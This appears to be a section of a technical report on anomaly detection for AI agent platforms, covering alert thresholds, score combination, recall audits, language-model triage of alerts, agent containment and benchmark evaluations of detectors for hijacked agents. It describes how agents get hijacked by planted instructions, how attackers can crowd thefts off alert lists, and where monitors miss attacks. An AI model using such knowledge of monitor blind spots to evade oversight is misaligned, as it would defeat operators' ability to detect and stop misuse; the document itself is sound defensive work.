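| Intrusion scoring 5.5 on an assistant | Found | Missed |

With one global threshold, nearly all the false alerts come from the assistants, which run only a tenth of the sessions. Their owners would get tired of the alerts, while a thief could make a narrow agent behave noticeably out of character without raising one. Separate thresholds give both groups the same false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000. They make intrusions on narrow agents easier to detect, but an assistant must deviate much further from its baseline to trigger an alert.

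A separate threshold for each agent would be more specific, but individual agents often have too little history to set one. Setting a threshold for each group of similar agents is a practical compromise.

An operator may want to accept a higher false-positive rate for agents that can do more damage. An agent that can pay suppliers should get more of the alert budget than one that looks up public holidays, even if both are equally predictable. The operator could set the false-positive rate at 1 in 10,000 for the payment agent and 1 in a million for the holiday agent.

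The third option is a daily list of the *k* highest scores, which needs no calibration set. On a typical day, a list of the top 30 would contain much the same sessions as the global threshold flags, so it would also consist mostly of assistant sessions. The two methods differ on unusual days. If an attacker hijacks 200 agents at once, at least 170 of those sessions stay off the list, although the size of the attack should be obvious from the scores.

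An attacker could push the real theft off the fixed-length list by running dozens of bizarre but harmless sessions on one account. The operator can prevent this by limiting how many places one user or agent can take. To deal with large attacks, the operator can also add to the list every session that scores above a very high fixed threshold.

### Weighing false alerts against misses

The best threshold also depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that a particular session is an intrusion, given its score. This is not the conformal p-value, which describes how often harmless sessions score that high. If the session raises an alert, the expected cost of a mistake is (1 − *p*) × *c*_false, where *c*_false is the cost of a false alert. If it doesn't, the expected cost is *p* × *c*_miss, where *c*_miss is the cost of a missed intrusion. An alert is worthwhile when

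(1 − *p*) × *c*_false < *p* × *c*_miss

which rearranges to

*p* > *c*_false / (*c*_false + *c*_miss).

Suppose a false alert costs $50 in analyst time and a missed intrusion costs $50,000. The operator should then alert whenever the probability of an intrusion exceeds 50/50,050, or about 0.1%, which means accepting up to 1,000 false alerts for each real one.

The cost of a miss should include only the loss that an alert could still prevent. If alerts arrive a day late and most of the data is already gone, that cost might be $5,000 instead of $50,000, which raises the probability needed to justify an alert to about 1%.

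An anomaly score doesn't provide *p* directly, but the operator can estimate it from the results of past investigations. If analysts examined 400 alerts with scores between 5 and 6 and found two intrusions, *p* is roughly 0.5% in that range, though an estimate based on two cases is very uncertain. With a base rate of 10 in a million and the first set of costs, a score justifies an alert if it is at least about 100 times as common among intrusions as among harmless sessions.

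Staffing may limit the number of alerts before cost does. In the example with a million sessions, a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces 1,008 alerts a day. At $50 per alert, examining the 1,000 false ones costs $50,000, while catching the eight real ones could prevent $400,000 in losses. But at half an hour per alert, the team would need 504 hours a day, or 63 analysts working eight-hour shifts. A company with two analysts can examine only 32 alerts a day, so it has to raise the threshold well above the level the cost rule gives and lose some alerts that are worth examining.

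When staff time is limited, the most useful way to rank the remaining alerts is by *p* × *c*_miss. A session with a 0.5% chance of causing a $1 million loss comes before one with a 2% chance of causing a $10,000 loss, because the expected losses are $5,000 and $200. The team can also judge whether another analyst would be worth the salary by looking at the expected loss from the highest-ranked alert that nobody has time to examine.

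Published advice differs on whether to prefer false alerts or missed attacks. In *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning*, Stamp (2022) found far more false positives than expected when detecting malicious commands, but still considers it better for analysts to sift through extra false alerts than to risk missing an attack. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* emphasises that acting on every signal is expensive when intruders are rare, and analyses policies that wait before responding. The cost rule supports Stamp's view as long as analysts have time to spare. Once they are fully occupied, each extra false alert takes time from another alert that might be real.

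### Estimating what the detector misses

Raising the threshold reduces false alerts at once, which everyone can see. The additional missed intrusions are invisible unless the operator looks for them.

The security team can estimate recall by planting test attacks, as Salesforce plans to do in its purple-team exercise. The team can use test accounts on the live platform, or copies of real agents, and count how many attacks raise alerts. If the detector finds 40 of 50, its estimated recall is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. Repeating the count at several thresholds shows how much recall falls with each reduction in false alerts. The operator has to keep the test sessions out of the baselines.

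The result applies only to attacks like the staged ones. If 45 of the 50 staged attacks are bulk exports, a recall of 80% is weak evidence that the detector would catch a thief who takes one valuable record. The operator should report recall separately for each type of attack, although ten attempts per type give only a rough estimate.

The other way is to have analysts examine a random sample of sessions that raised no alert. This can reveal kinds of misuse that nobody thought to stage, but it needs very large samples when intrusions are rare. In the running example, the detector misses two intrusions among almost a million unflagged sessions. A random sample of 1,000 has about a 0.2% chance of including either of them.

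Finding no intrusions in such a sample is weak evidence that few were missed. If an audit of *n* random sessions finds none, the 95% upper limit on their share is about 3/*n*. For 1,000 sessions this is 0.3%, which would still allow about 3,000 missed intrusions a day on a platform with a million daily sessions. Lowering the limit to ten a day would require auditing 300,000 sessions. Small audits are more useful for common problems. If 1% of sessions involved a type of misuse, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

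The operator can make an audit more efficient by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where missed intrusions are more likely. If analysts examine 200 of the 2,000 sessions closest to the threshold and find one intrusion, they can estimate that there are ten among all 2,000, since they examined a tenth of them. The sample still needs some low-scoring sessions, because a hijack that stays within an agent's normal range may score near zero. Analysts can also fail to recognise an intrusion in a session they examine, so audits tend to underestimate the number of missed intrusions.

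Incidents discovered without the detector, such as through a customer's complaint, provide a third check. The operator can replay them through the detector and count how many would have raised an alert. These incidents are real, but they overrepresent attacks that people notice on their own.

### Recall and review volume in a product-abuse detector

The security company CrowdStrike used both staged and real incidents to test a detector for abuse of its own product. In a typical case of abuse, an intruder signs in to a customer's security console with a stolen account and turns off warnings. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (Drew, Brautbar and colleagues, 2026) describes the detector, which monitors people's accounts rather than AI agents.

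Its first stage uses an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and treats events as anomalous if a few splits separate them from the rest. After CrowdStrike had removed the types of event with no potential for abuse, Drew and colleagues measured how many known cases of abuse this stage caught as they changed the share of events it passed on. It caught all of them when it passed on 20% of events, but only about 40% when it passed on 2.5% or less. Catching the remaining 60% therefore meant passing on at least eight times as many events.

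A second stage combines the anomaly score with experts' ratings of risk factors, such as a suspicious network provider, and sends only the highest-scoring events to investigators. The team set the final threshold so that investigators would receive fewer alerts a month than from the company's existing rules. The system raised 30% fewer alerts than the rules and caught 39% of 28 known cases from a three-month period, compared with 4% for the rules.

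The 39% is based on few cases, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 24% to 58%. The figure may also be too favourable, because the team tuned the final score's weights on the same data, as Drew and colleagues acknowledge.

A five-month trial on new data avoided that problem. Investigators found 23 real cases among the 173 alerts they examined from the new system, a precision of 13.3%, and 71 among the 1,925 they examined from the rules, or 3.7%. They therefore reviewed about eight alerts per real case with the new system and 27 with the rules. Of the new system's 23 cases, 19 had not appeared among the rules' high-priority alerts. The trial could not measure recall because nobody knew how many cases both systems had missed.

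## Combining scores and triaging alerts

A session on an agent platform can have three anomaly scores, one for its user, one for its agent and one for its organisation. Analysts work through a single list of alerts, so the operator needs a rule for combining them into one score. The choice of rule matters most when the three scores disagree, as they often do in an intrusion.

### Maximum, weighted sum and noisy-OR

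Suppose the detector has converted each distance into a risk between 0 and 1 (the values here are invented). The first two sessions in the table are the earlier examples of the clerk's stolen account and the controller's hijacked invoice agent. The third is the company's first export of payroll data, which is harmless but somewhat unusual for everyone involved.

| Session | User | Agent | Organisation | Maximum | Weighted sum | Noisy-OR |
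|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stolen account | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| Hijacked agent | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| Harmless export | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.94 |

The weighted sum multiplies each risk by a weight, here one third, and adds the results. Noisy-OR is

*r* = 1 − (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)(1 − *r*₃)

which is the probability that at least one of three independent warnings is right.

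The weighted sum ranks the harmless export above both intrusions, because two ordinary scores dilute each intrusion's alarming one. Giving the agent's score half the total weight raises the hijack to 0.50 but lowers the stolen account to 0.30, so the operator has to decide which intrusion is more worrying. The maximum ranks both intrusions above the export, but it ignores agreement between baselines, so three risks of 0.9 score no higher than one. Noisy-OR raises the score when baselines agree, in this case too much. It counts the size of the export three times, once for each baseline, and so ranks the export slightly above the intrusions.

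### Fisher's method and the dependence problem

P-values put the three scores on a common scale. Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of the p-values:

*X* = −2 (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + ln *p*₃)

If the p-values are independent, *X* follows a chi-square distribution with six degrees of freedom for harmless sessions. *CODiT* (2022), which applies the method to conformal p-values for time series, gives a formula for the combined p-value. For three p-values it is

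*p* = *t* (1 + *L* + *L*²/2), where *t* = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ and *L* = −ln *t*.

With three p-values of 0.01, *t* is one in a million and *L* is 13.8, so the combined p-value is about 0.00011, or 1 in 9,000.

But the false alarms of the three baselines can coincide. If all three p-values reflect only the number of records read and always agree, three values of 0.01 are no stronger evidence than one. With a million sessions a day, an operator using Fisher's formula would expect this threshold to produce about 110 false alerts a day, but it would actually produce 10,000. *A Unified Combination Framework for Dependent Tests* (2024) warns that ignoring dependence often severely distorts the error rate of Fisher's method.

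The simplest remedy is to calculate *X* for a calibration set of harmless sessions and set the threshold from those values. This accounts for any dependence, but a strict threshold again requires a long history.

Another option is to multiply the smallest p-value by three. This is the Bonferroni correction, and it is safe under any dependence. The Cauchy combination is less cautious:

*p* = ½ + (1/π) arctan(average of tan(π(*p*ᵢ − ½)))

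According to *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (2020), it is exact both for independent p-values and for p-values that always move together.

| Three p-values | Fisher, assuming independence | Three times the smallest | Cauchy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.00011 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.0001, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.0017 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
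| 0.001, 0.5, 0.999 | 0.019 | 0.003 | 0.5 |

The second row resembles a hijack that only the agent's baseline reveals. *Combine and Conquer* (2024) lists sensitivity to the smallest p-value as a strength of Fisher's method. Fisher's method is more sensitive than a plain average, which would be 0.33 here, but the other two rules react even more strongly. *On p-value combination of independent and frequent signals* (2022) notes that Fisher's method can be poor at detection when only some of the p-values carry a signal.

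In the third row, the session is very unusual for the agent but extremely typical for the organisation, and the two p-values cancel out in the Cauchy combination. A conformal p-value can be exactly 1, which would outweigh any evidence of an intrusion. Capping p-values at 0.99 reduces the combined p-value in this row to 0.003.

At very low false-positive rates, the Cauchy combination may offer little advantage over the Bonferroni correction. *Aggregating Dependent Signals with Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests* (Gui, 2023) proves that the two become equivalent as the rate approaches zero if the scores are jointly normal and not perfectly correlated. Its simulations suggest that the Cauchy combination keeps an advantage when the scores have heavier tails and tend to be extreme together. An operator who wants a simple rule can therefore start with the Bonferroni correction, which for three scores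 is three times the smallest p-value.

*Meta-analysis of mid-p-values* (2015) used 58 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where testers had staged an attack from four computers. It combined the p-values of each computer's new connections and ranked the computers by the result. Fisher's method failed completely with ordinary p-values, which are too high for counts because they include the whole probability of the observed value. A mid-p-value includes only half of it. If 90% of sessions read no confidential files, a session that reads none has an ordinary p-value of 1 and a mid-p-value of 0.55.

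With mid-p-values, the best method ranked one of the four computers second, but the other three 384th, 550th and 1,079th. *Bayesian Models Applied to Cyber Security Anomaly Detection Problems* (2020) reports that a different model of the network, with Pearson's rule instead of Fisher's, ranked the same computer first.

### Canale's simulated company

Canale compared combination rules under a fixed alert budget in the November 2026 simulation that also tested baselines for each hour of the day. The simulated company is based on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure and is not an agent platform. It has 200 employees with 343 devices, and 23 services running on 166 machines. Together they produce about 415,000 events a day in 35 logs.

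The 26 attack types cover misuse of people's accounts, misuse of services and machines, and malicious behaviour by running programs. In one type, an account appears in Zurich and 40 minutes later in São Paulo. In another, an employee uses emergency access when there is no emergency. Eighteen types leave traces in one layer of the company's systems, such as its data storage, and eight leave traces in two or three. The simulator also generates harmless activity that resembles an attack, such as nightly backups and engineers responding to real incidents.

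Every detector processed the same ten simulated 36-hour periods and used the first 12 hours for training. For the remaining time, Canale sorted each detector's alerts by score and measured how many attacks the detector found before exceeding ten false positives a day.

| Detector | False positives a day | Recall | Recall within ten false positives a day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rules for single events | 4,640 | 73% | 0% |
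| Baselines for each person, device, service or program | 317 | 56% | 7% |
| Noisy-OR | 290 | 62% | 10% |
| Rarity-weighted noisy-OR | 30 | 62% | 49% |
| Tuned rules | 62 | 60% | 52% |
| Tuned rarity-weighted fusion | 11 | 63% | 63% |
| Tuned graph fusion | 19 | 71% | 71% |

Fusion here means combining warnings from rules and baselines into one risk score for each entity (a person, device or service). "Tuned" means that the system used the first 12 hours to learn which rules fired on each entity's harmless activity, then suppressed those rules for that entity, much as a security team adds exceptions.

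The rule for combining scores made a large difference even when the warnings were identical. Within the budget, adding the scores found 2% of the attacks, noisy-OR found 10%, taking the maximum found 16%, and rarity-weighted noisy-OR found 49%. A sum lets many routine warnings outrank one serious warning. The maximum avoids that but misses attacks that produce several weak warnings and no strong one.

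### Rarity weighting and linked entities

Rarity weighting reduces the influence of rules that fire often. If a warning has a score *s* and its rule fires *f* times a day across the company, its weight is

*w* = *s* / (1 + *f*/10).

A warning with a score of 0.8 has a weight of 0.73 if its rule fires once a day and 0.07 if it fires 100 times. Each new warning then updates the risk by noisy-OR:

new risk = 1 − (1 − old risk)(1 − *w*)

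The system raises an alert when the risk reaches 0.7, provided that at least two different warnings agree or one has a weight of at least 0.5. One of the rare warnings is therefore enough to raise an alert, but ten of the frequent ones in quick succession are not, because they raise the risk from 0 to only 0.53.

The risk halves every six hours. When Canale lengthened this half-life from one hour to 24, false positives rose from about 10 to 120 a day, and recall within the budget fell from 56% to 33%. A short half-life works well for detecting quick thefts, but if an attacker waits a day between steps, the risk from each step is almost gone before the next. Canale recommends a separate detector for slow attacks.

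Adding up evidence over a few hours helps detect faint attacks. Canale planted groups of three weak anomalies on the same person or service, a few hours apart. Rarity-weighted fusion found 70% of the groups, compared with 25% for the rules that examine single events.

Rarity weighting can miss more attacks when a useful warning becomes common. In a test with malicious new programs, fusion without a separate malware classifier found 70% of the attacks. Once employees also installed 300 harmless new programs a day, the warning for an unfamiliar program lost nearly all its weight, and fusion found only 5%. An agent platform would face the same problem if customers added new tools every day and the detector relied on the first use of a tool as a warning.

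Graph fusion also passes risk between linked entities. For example, a warning on a laptop adds 40% of its weight to the laptop's owner, so weak signs in different logs can add up on one person. To test the effect of the links, Canale removed them and kept the same warnings. Within the budget, recall fell from 81% to 62% on attacks that crossed several layers, but only from 66% to 63% on single-layer attacks. The links also made more work for analysts, because each detected attack opened an average of 4.3 case files with them and 2.2 without.

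An agent platform could link users, agents, sessions and tables in the same way. It would have to stop risk from spreading through an agent the whole company uses, or one suspicious session would make every employee look riskier. Canale's system passes no risk through entities with more than 150 neighbours.

### Larger fleets, unfamiliar attacks and real logs

When the number of people and the volume of traffic both increased tenfold, recall within ten false positives a day fell from 62% to 32% for a tuned system that sent severe rule matches straight to analysts and fused the rest. False alerts from rarity-weighted fusion rose only from 31 to 34 a day, so recall can fall even when the number of alerts is stable. Monitoring a growing platform therefore requires checking whether intrusions still rank near the top.

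Unfamiliar attacks caused a larger drop in detection. Canale wrote ten of the 26 attack types only after finalizing the rules. Tuned graph fusion detected 97% of the attacks of the earlier types and 30% of those of the later types, while tuned rarity-weighted fusion fell from 90% to 22%. The overall figures of 63% and 71% average both groups, so they depend on how many attacks resemble ones the designer already had in mind.

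The results are also optimistic because Canale used the correct labels to set each detector's threshold at ten false positives a day. When Canale fixed the thresholds on three simulated periods and tested them on seven others, the tuned fusion systems' recall stayed within one percentage point, but they exceeded the false-positive budget in two to four of the seven test periods.

Results on outside data were much weaker. On login records from Los Alamos, the baselines found 37% of the testers' attacks but raised 32,000 false alerts a day. With a limit of 100 false alerts a day, neither the baselines nor ordinary fusion found any attacks. The only success within that limit came when Canale added a neural network that predicts which computers a user will connect to, which produced a single alert covering 19 of 169 attacks. On records from a computer in a US defence research exercise, graph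 fusion found all three labelled attacks at 109 false positives a day, but no system found any of them with ten or fewer false positives a day.

The ranking changed on CERT, a synthetic insider-threat dataset, where plain baselines found 53% of the insiders and graph fusion found 47%, with a limit of ten false positives a day. These versions were untuned, but the result shows that fusion doesn't always improve on its inputs.

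Canale attributes the failure at Los Alamos to having a single log and no tables linking people to devices. The simulated company has complete logs and all such links. It also has about 35 attacks a day among 200 people, far more than a real company would. Its employees behave too much alike, though Canale found that making them more varied did not change the ranking. One person designed the company, the attacks and the detectors, so the results need to be repeated independently. The percentages should not be used as forecasts for an agent platform. The effect of discounting frequent warnings is the most likely result to carry over, because it doesn't depend on the kind of system that produces the warnings.

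### Language models that close alerts

Triage is the first examination of an alert, to decide whether to close it or pass it on. An LLM can help by explaining the alert to an analyst, as Salesforce's second agent does, or by deciding which alerts to close before an analyst sees them. A poor explanation may mislead the analyst, who can still check the log, but a wrongly closed alert may receive no further attention.

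Canale tested the second use on a two-day simulation. For each alert from rarity-weighted fusion, the model received up to 25 of the underlying events, along with background such as the person's role and usual hours. It then labeled the alert malicious, benign or in need of review. A benign label with a stated confidence of at least 0.7 closed the alert. Fusion had detected 39 of the simulation's 73 attacks.

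| Triage | False positives a day | Detected attacks lost | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 32.7 | 0 of 39 | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small model | 2.7 | 17 of 39 | 30% |
| Flash-lite with limits on closing | 7.3 | 11 of 39 | 38% |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 of 39 | 37% |
| Gemini 4 with search tools | 9.3 | 9 of 39 | 41% |

The two models removed about 90% of the false positives but also left 31% to 44% of the detected attacks without any open alert. An operator who looked only at the shorter queue would consider the triage a success. Every event the models cited was in the material they had received, so they misjudged real events rather than inventing evidence.

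The limits in the third row allow the model to close an alert only if its reported confidence is at least 0.9 and the fusion score is below 0.9. They kept the model from dismissing six attacks but added 4.6 false positives a day. The limits depend partly on the model's reported confidence, which can be uninformative. A small model that Canale trained for the task reported 0.9 for every answer.

Improving the detector that feeds alerts to the model helped more. On one simulated world, Gemini 4 kept 37% of the attacks after ordinary rarity-weighted fusion and 67% after tuned graph fusion, with 3.3 false positives a day in both cases. In Canale's recommended system, alerts that score at least 0.9 and rare severe warnings go to analysts regardless of how the model classifies them. Over three simulated worlds, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts this way. The model kept the other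 25 and reduced false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. It closed 109 alerts that contained signs of attacks, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. In three new simulated worlds, the model lost four attacks.

### Why models dismiss real attacks

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) examines why models wrongly dismiss alerts. Its benchmark replays four days of recorded activity from an office network under attack. The replay produces 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack, and the model has to search the logs itself before dismissing each alert or passing it on. The researchers tested five ways of organising the investigation, all with GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and each dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts.

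Failed searches were one cause of dismissed attack alerts. With a method that searches step by step, the model dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result may mean only that the model searched for the wrong name or hour. Asking the model to review its own decision led to more errors. In one method, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong. In four of the five methods, the model had found fewer records before dismissing an alert than before passing one on, although dismissal ends the investigation.

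Tsegai and colleagues then built a system that assigns these roles to separate agents. One agent gathers evidence and commits to a conclusion, another challenges it without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and a third decides or asks for more evidence. The system can dismiss an alert only if it has positive evidence of harmless activity or has done a sufficiently complete search. It missed 3.1% of attack alerts and passed 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, close to the 18.0% that were attacks.

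This result is less impressive than it looks, because two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts in the sample and no harmless ones. Passing on only the alerts from those rules would have missed just 2.2% of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms, without an LLM. The explanation of how the models go wrong is more useful than the final score, and requiring positive evidence makes sense on any platform.

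Yan and colleagues' system for ordinary computers treats missing evidence differently. One agent tries to fit the suspicious events into a complete attack, from the first break-in to the theft. If it runs out of leads without finding a coherent attack, the system treats the remaining suspicions as false positives. This suits long campaigns with many steps, but a hijack on an agent platform may consist of one database query and one e-mail, which the system could dismiss as too incomplete to be an attack.

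### Google's analysis of agent traces

Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a product that monitors AI agents in three layers. Lightweight statistical and machine-learning models first pick out unusual sessions. A reasoning model then produces a verdict and a plain-language explanation for each flagged session. A third layer examines individual tool calls and their parameters. The service works on copies of the logs, so it does not slow the agents down, and it sends its findings to Google's security console.

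Unlike Salesforce's detector, Google's requires customers to log the contents of prompts and responses. These logs should help the model distinguish an export the user requested from one caused by a planted instruction, which is impossible from record counts alone. Some customers may not permit this logging. Customers must request access to the detector, and it covers only agents that use Google's development kit and hosting.

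The overview contains no detection or false-positive rates. The reasoning model in the second layer examines flagged sessions, so it probably can't catch an intrusion that the screening misses. If the screening caught 80% of intrusions and the model correctly judged 75% of those, the system would catch 60%. An operator evaluating such a product should therefore ask for the recall of each layer.

In Canale's simulation, a model call took 0.9 to 6.1 seconds and cost up to about one cent. Calling the model on the 85 fused alerts that reached it each day was cheap, but calling it on all 422,509 underlying daily events would have been expensive, which is why the events are screened first.

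### Batch scoring and live scoring

A detector that scores sessions overnight, as Salesforce's does, can raise an alert as late as a day after the theft. In Canale's simulation, the median time from the start of an attack to the alert was three seconds with continuous processing, about four minutes with batches every five minutes and 39 minutes with hourly batches. The detector found the same attacks in all three cases. An operator who can't score sessions continuously could still shorten the delay considerably by scoring them hourly instead of nightly.

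These figures don't account for the problems of scoring an unfinished session. The number of records read can only rise, so a session that has exceeded its limit will still exceed it at the end. Other features can return to normal as the session continues. For example, an agent that starts with three database calls has an extreme mix of tools at that point, but can have a normal mix ten calls later. The operator can avoid this problem by comparing a session's first ten calls with the first ten calls of earlier sessions.

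Repeated scoring also gives a harmless session more chances to raise an alert. If the detector checks a session after each of 20 calls and each check has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the rate for the whole session is between 0.1% and 2%, depending on how closely the checks agree. The operator can control this session-wide rate by setting the threshold from the highest score that each past session reached.

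### Stopping an agent automatically

Live scoring prevents harm only if a person or software acts on the alert in time. Canale simulated both for the same 73 attacks. When a person reviewed every alert, the company contained 32 attacks after a median of 28.7 minutes, with 76 reviews a day. When the model isolated accounts or machines by itself, the company contained only 17 attacks, because the model had closed alerts for other attacks. The median time fell to 8.9 minutes and the number of reviews to six a day. Two of the 16 automatic actions a day hit harmless activity, such as an engineer's response to an incident.

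Canale concludes that automatic action suits only a few cases where confidence is high and a mistake would do little damage. On an agent platform, mistakenly ending one session does less damage than disabling an agent that 200 employees use. Whether to suspend the user or the agent also depends on which baseline raised the alert. If someone has stolen a clerk's password, the platform should suspend the clerk's account, because suspending the reporting agent leaves the thief free to use another agent. If planted text has hijacked the invoice agent, the platform should suspend the agent, because suspending the controller who was using it leaves the agent open to the same text when the next employee uses it.

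AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends a fixed order of steps:

1. Save the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations for investigators.
2. Revoke its credentials.
3. Notify the workflows that depend on it, so that they can switch to a safe alternative.

Stopping the agent's program is not enough, because the program could restart with the same identity and permissions. Saving a snapshot of the evidence first prevents its loss, but the agent can keep working while the snapshot is taken. If the agent is sending customer data to an outsider, the operator may prefer to block outgoing messages before taking the snapshot.

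AWS also advises customers to let staff isolate or restore an agent manually, to require more than one person's approval for restoring it, and to rehearse the procedure every quarter. A rehearsal would show how long it takes to isolate the agent and what else stops working as a result.

### Learning from analysts' verdicts

The verdict on each investigated alert can improve the system, most simply through an exception for a particular rule and agent. In Canale's simulation, such exceptions reduced the false positives from one set of rules from 4,310 a day to 62, while recall fell from 69% to 60%. An exception should be as narrow as possible. If an exception lets the reporting agent read up to 5,000 supplier records on Mondays, the agent still triggers an alert when it reads payroll data. Ignoring its record counts altogether would hide a theft. An expiry date forces someone to reconsider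 the exception when the agent's job changes.

Operators can also use verdicts to set the weights in the combination rule. Canale trained a model on labelled simulations to combine the warnings. On new simulations, the model found 59% of the attacks within the budget, compared with 45% for rarity weighting. Training such a model requires many confirmed attacks, which few operators have.

The same shortage affects training a triage model. Canale trained a small open model on 1,208 labelled alerts, more than half of which involved attacks. In new simulations, the trained model wrongly closed 27% of attack alerts, compared with 45% for flash-lite. When Canale left ten attack types out of the training data, the model wrongly closed 36% of the alerts about those types, but a second pass through the data reduced this to 13%. At 30 alerts a day, a platform could collect 1,208 verdicts in about 40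 days, but probably only a few would concern intrusions.

A further round of training, which rewarded the model for correct verdicts, raised the rate of wrongful closures for the unfamiliar types to between 43% and 86%. Canale suspects that the reward caused this, because it favored closing an alert over sending it for review whenever the chance of an attack was below 40%. The costs assumed earlier for false alerts and missed intrusions would justify a review when that chance was only 0.1%. However, a larger penalty for closing attacks gave mixed results, so the cause remains uncertain.

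Verdicts are also a biased sample, because analysts judge only the alerts that reach them. If a model wrongly closes alerts about a certain kind of hijack, no analyst corrects it, and retraining on the verdicts can reinforce the mistake. Analysts should therefore also review a random sample of the alerts the model closed. In Tsegai and colleagues' benchmark, the best of the five methods dismissed about 1,100 alerts, 91 of which came from the attack, so a random check of 50 would have found about four of those.

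## What tests on recorded agent traces have found

Canale's figures for combining scores come from a simulated company without AI agents. Other researchers have tested detectors on recorded agent sessions, and these tests show more directly how well detectors can distinguish hijacks and mistakes from normal activity. Many of the results are reported as AUROC, a measure that can be very high even when nearly all of a detector's alerts are false.

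### What AUROC measures

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless session. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest.

Suppose three attacks score 9, 6 and 4, and four harmless sessions score 7, 5, 3 and 1. The attack scores higher in nine of the 12 possible pairs of an attack and a harmless session, so the AUROC is 9/12, or 0.75. If the detector flags scores of 6 or higher, it raises two true alerts and one false one.

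Suppose there are 100 harmless sessions at each of those four scores instead of one. The attack still scores higher in three-quarters of the pairs, so the AUROC is still 0.75. But the same threshold raises 100 false alerts and two true ones, so precision falls from 67% to 2%.

AUROC also includes performance at thresholds that no operator would choose. It averages recall over every false-positive rate from 0% to 100%, but a platform with a million sessions a day needs a rate well below 0.1%.

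### Eleven evaluations and two benchmarks

In October 2026, Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven published evaluations of detectors for hijacked or misbehaving agents. In test sets that contained both harmless and abnormal sessions, 16% to 86% of the sessions were abnormal. None of the evaluations varied that share, and six did not test on data from a second benchmark or source. Only one tested against attackers who adapted to the detector. The audit was not a systematic review and may have missed some work.

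They then ran their own tests on two benchmarks, AgentDrift and AgentDojo.

| | AgentDrift | AgentDojo |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary harmless sessions | 4,000 | 392 |
| Hard negatives | 1,500 | – |
| Failed attacks | 1,500 | 4,987 |
| Successful attacks | 5,536 | 2,294 |
| Different tools | 103 | 67 |

A language model wrote the AgentDrift sessions, which cover e-mail, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. Hard negatives are harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. The AgentDojo sessions are recordings of five models from 2024 and early 2025 working in its simulated environments. One of them, GPT-4o, accounts for 81% of the successful attacks. The two benchmarks share only seven tools.

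Abbasi and colleagues compared several detectors. The simplest is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. It uses ten behavioural features, such as the number of calls, that don't name any tools. A second version adds a count for each tool. A small neural network uses the ten features and the order of the tools. Two other detectors use the content of the session, one as numerical representations of each step and the other as words and pairs of words.

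All of these detectors were trained on sessions labelled as attacks or harmless. None compared a session with the history of its own user or agent, so the results don't directly test per-agent baselines. The effect of rare attacks applies to any detector, but the findings about new tools and new benchmarks apply to per-agent baselines only by analogy.

The researchers set each trained detector's threshold at the score that 80% of the attacks in the training data reached, and they did not adjust it to the test data. An operator also has to set a threshold without seeing future sessions.

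### Mostly false alerts when attacks are rare

The table shows the results on AgentDrift if 2% of sessions were attacks, which is still a high rate for a real platform. Of the harmless sessions, 27% are hard negatives.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | Alerts per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Behavioural features | 0.830 | 80% | 28% | 5.4% | 294 |
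| Behavioural features and tool counts | 0.879 | 77% | 19% | 7.6% | 203 |
| Behavioural features and tool order | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 24% | 58 |

The second detector raises many false alerts despite its high AUROC of 0.879. Among 1,000 sessions with 20 attacks, it finds about 15 of them and raises 188 false alerts, or about 12 for every true one. If only one session in 1,000 were an attack, precision would fall to 0.4%.

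The third detector has three times the precision but only a slightly higher AUROC. Its precision is higher because its false-positive rate is much lower, but it also misses more attacks. AUROC alone does not show either difference.

Precision also depends heavily on what the harmless sessions are like. The detector with tool counts flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions and 39% of hard negatives. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if every harmless session were ordinary and 3.9% if every one were a hard negative. Precision on a platform with many legitimate bulk exports could therefore be much lower than a benchmark's average suggests.

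### When half the tools are new

The second experiment tested what happens when agents use tools that were not in the detector's training data. Abbasi and colleagues define tool coverage as the share of calls in the test sessions whose tool also appeared in training. They lowered coverage by hiding some of the tool names in the test sessions and left everything else unchanged.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False-positive rate, all known | False-positive rate, none known |
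|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Behavioural features | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
| With tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| With tool order | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 74% |

As coverage fell, the best detector gradually became the worst. The version with tool counts lost its lead over the version without them somewhere between 78% and 48% coverage, and at 48% its AUROC was 0.825.

The cause was inputs that never occurred in training. The logistic regression received a row of zeros for any session with only unfamiliar tools. When the researchers removed a whole domain and its tools from training, the model's weights caused this row to multiply the estimated odds of an attack by five to seven for every session in that domain, harmless or not. The neural network had a marker for unknown tools, but the marker never appeared in its training data, so its effect on the score was largely accidental.

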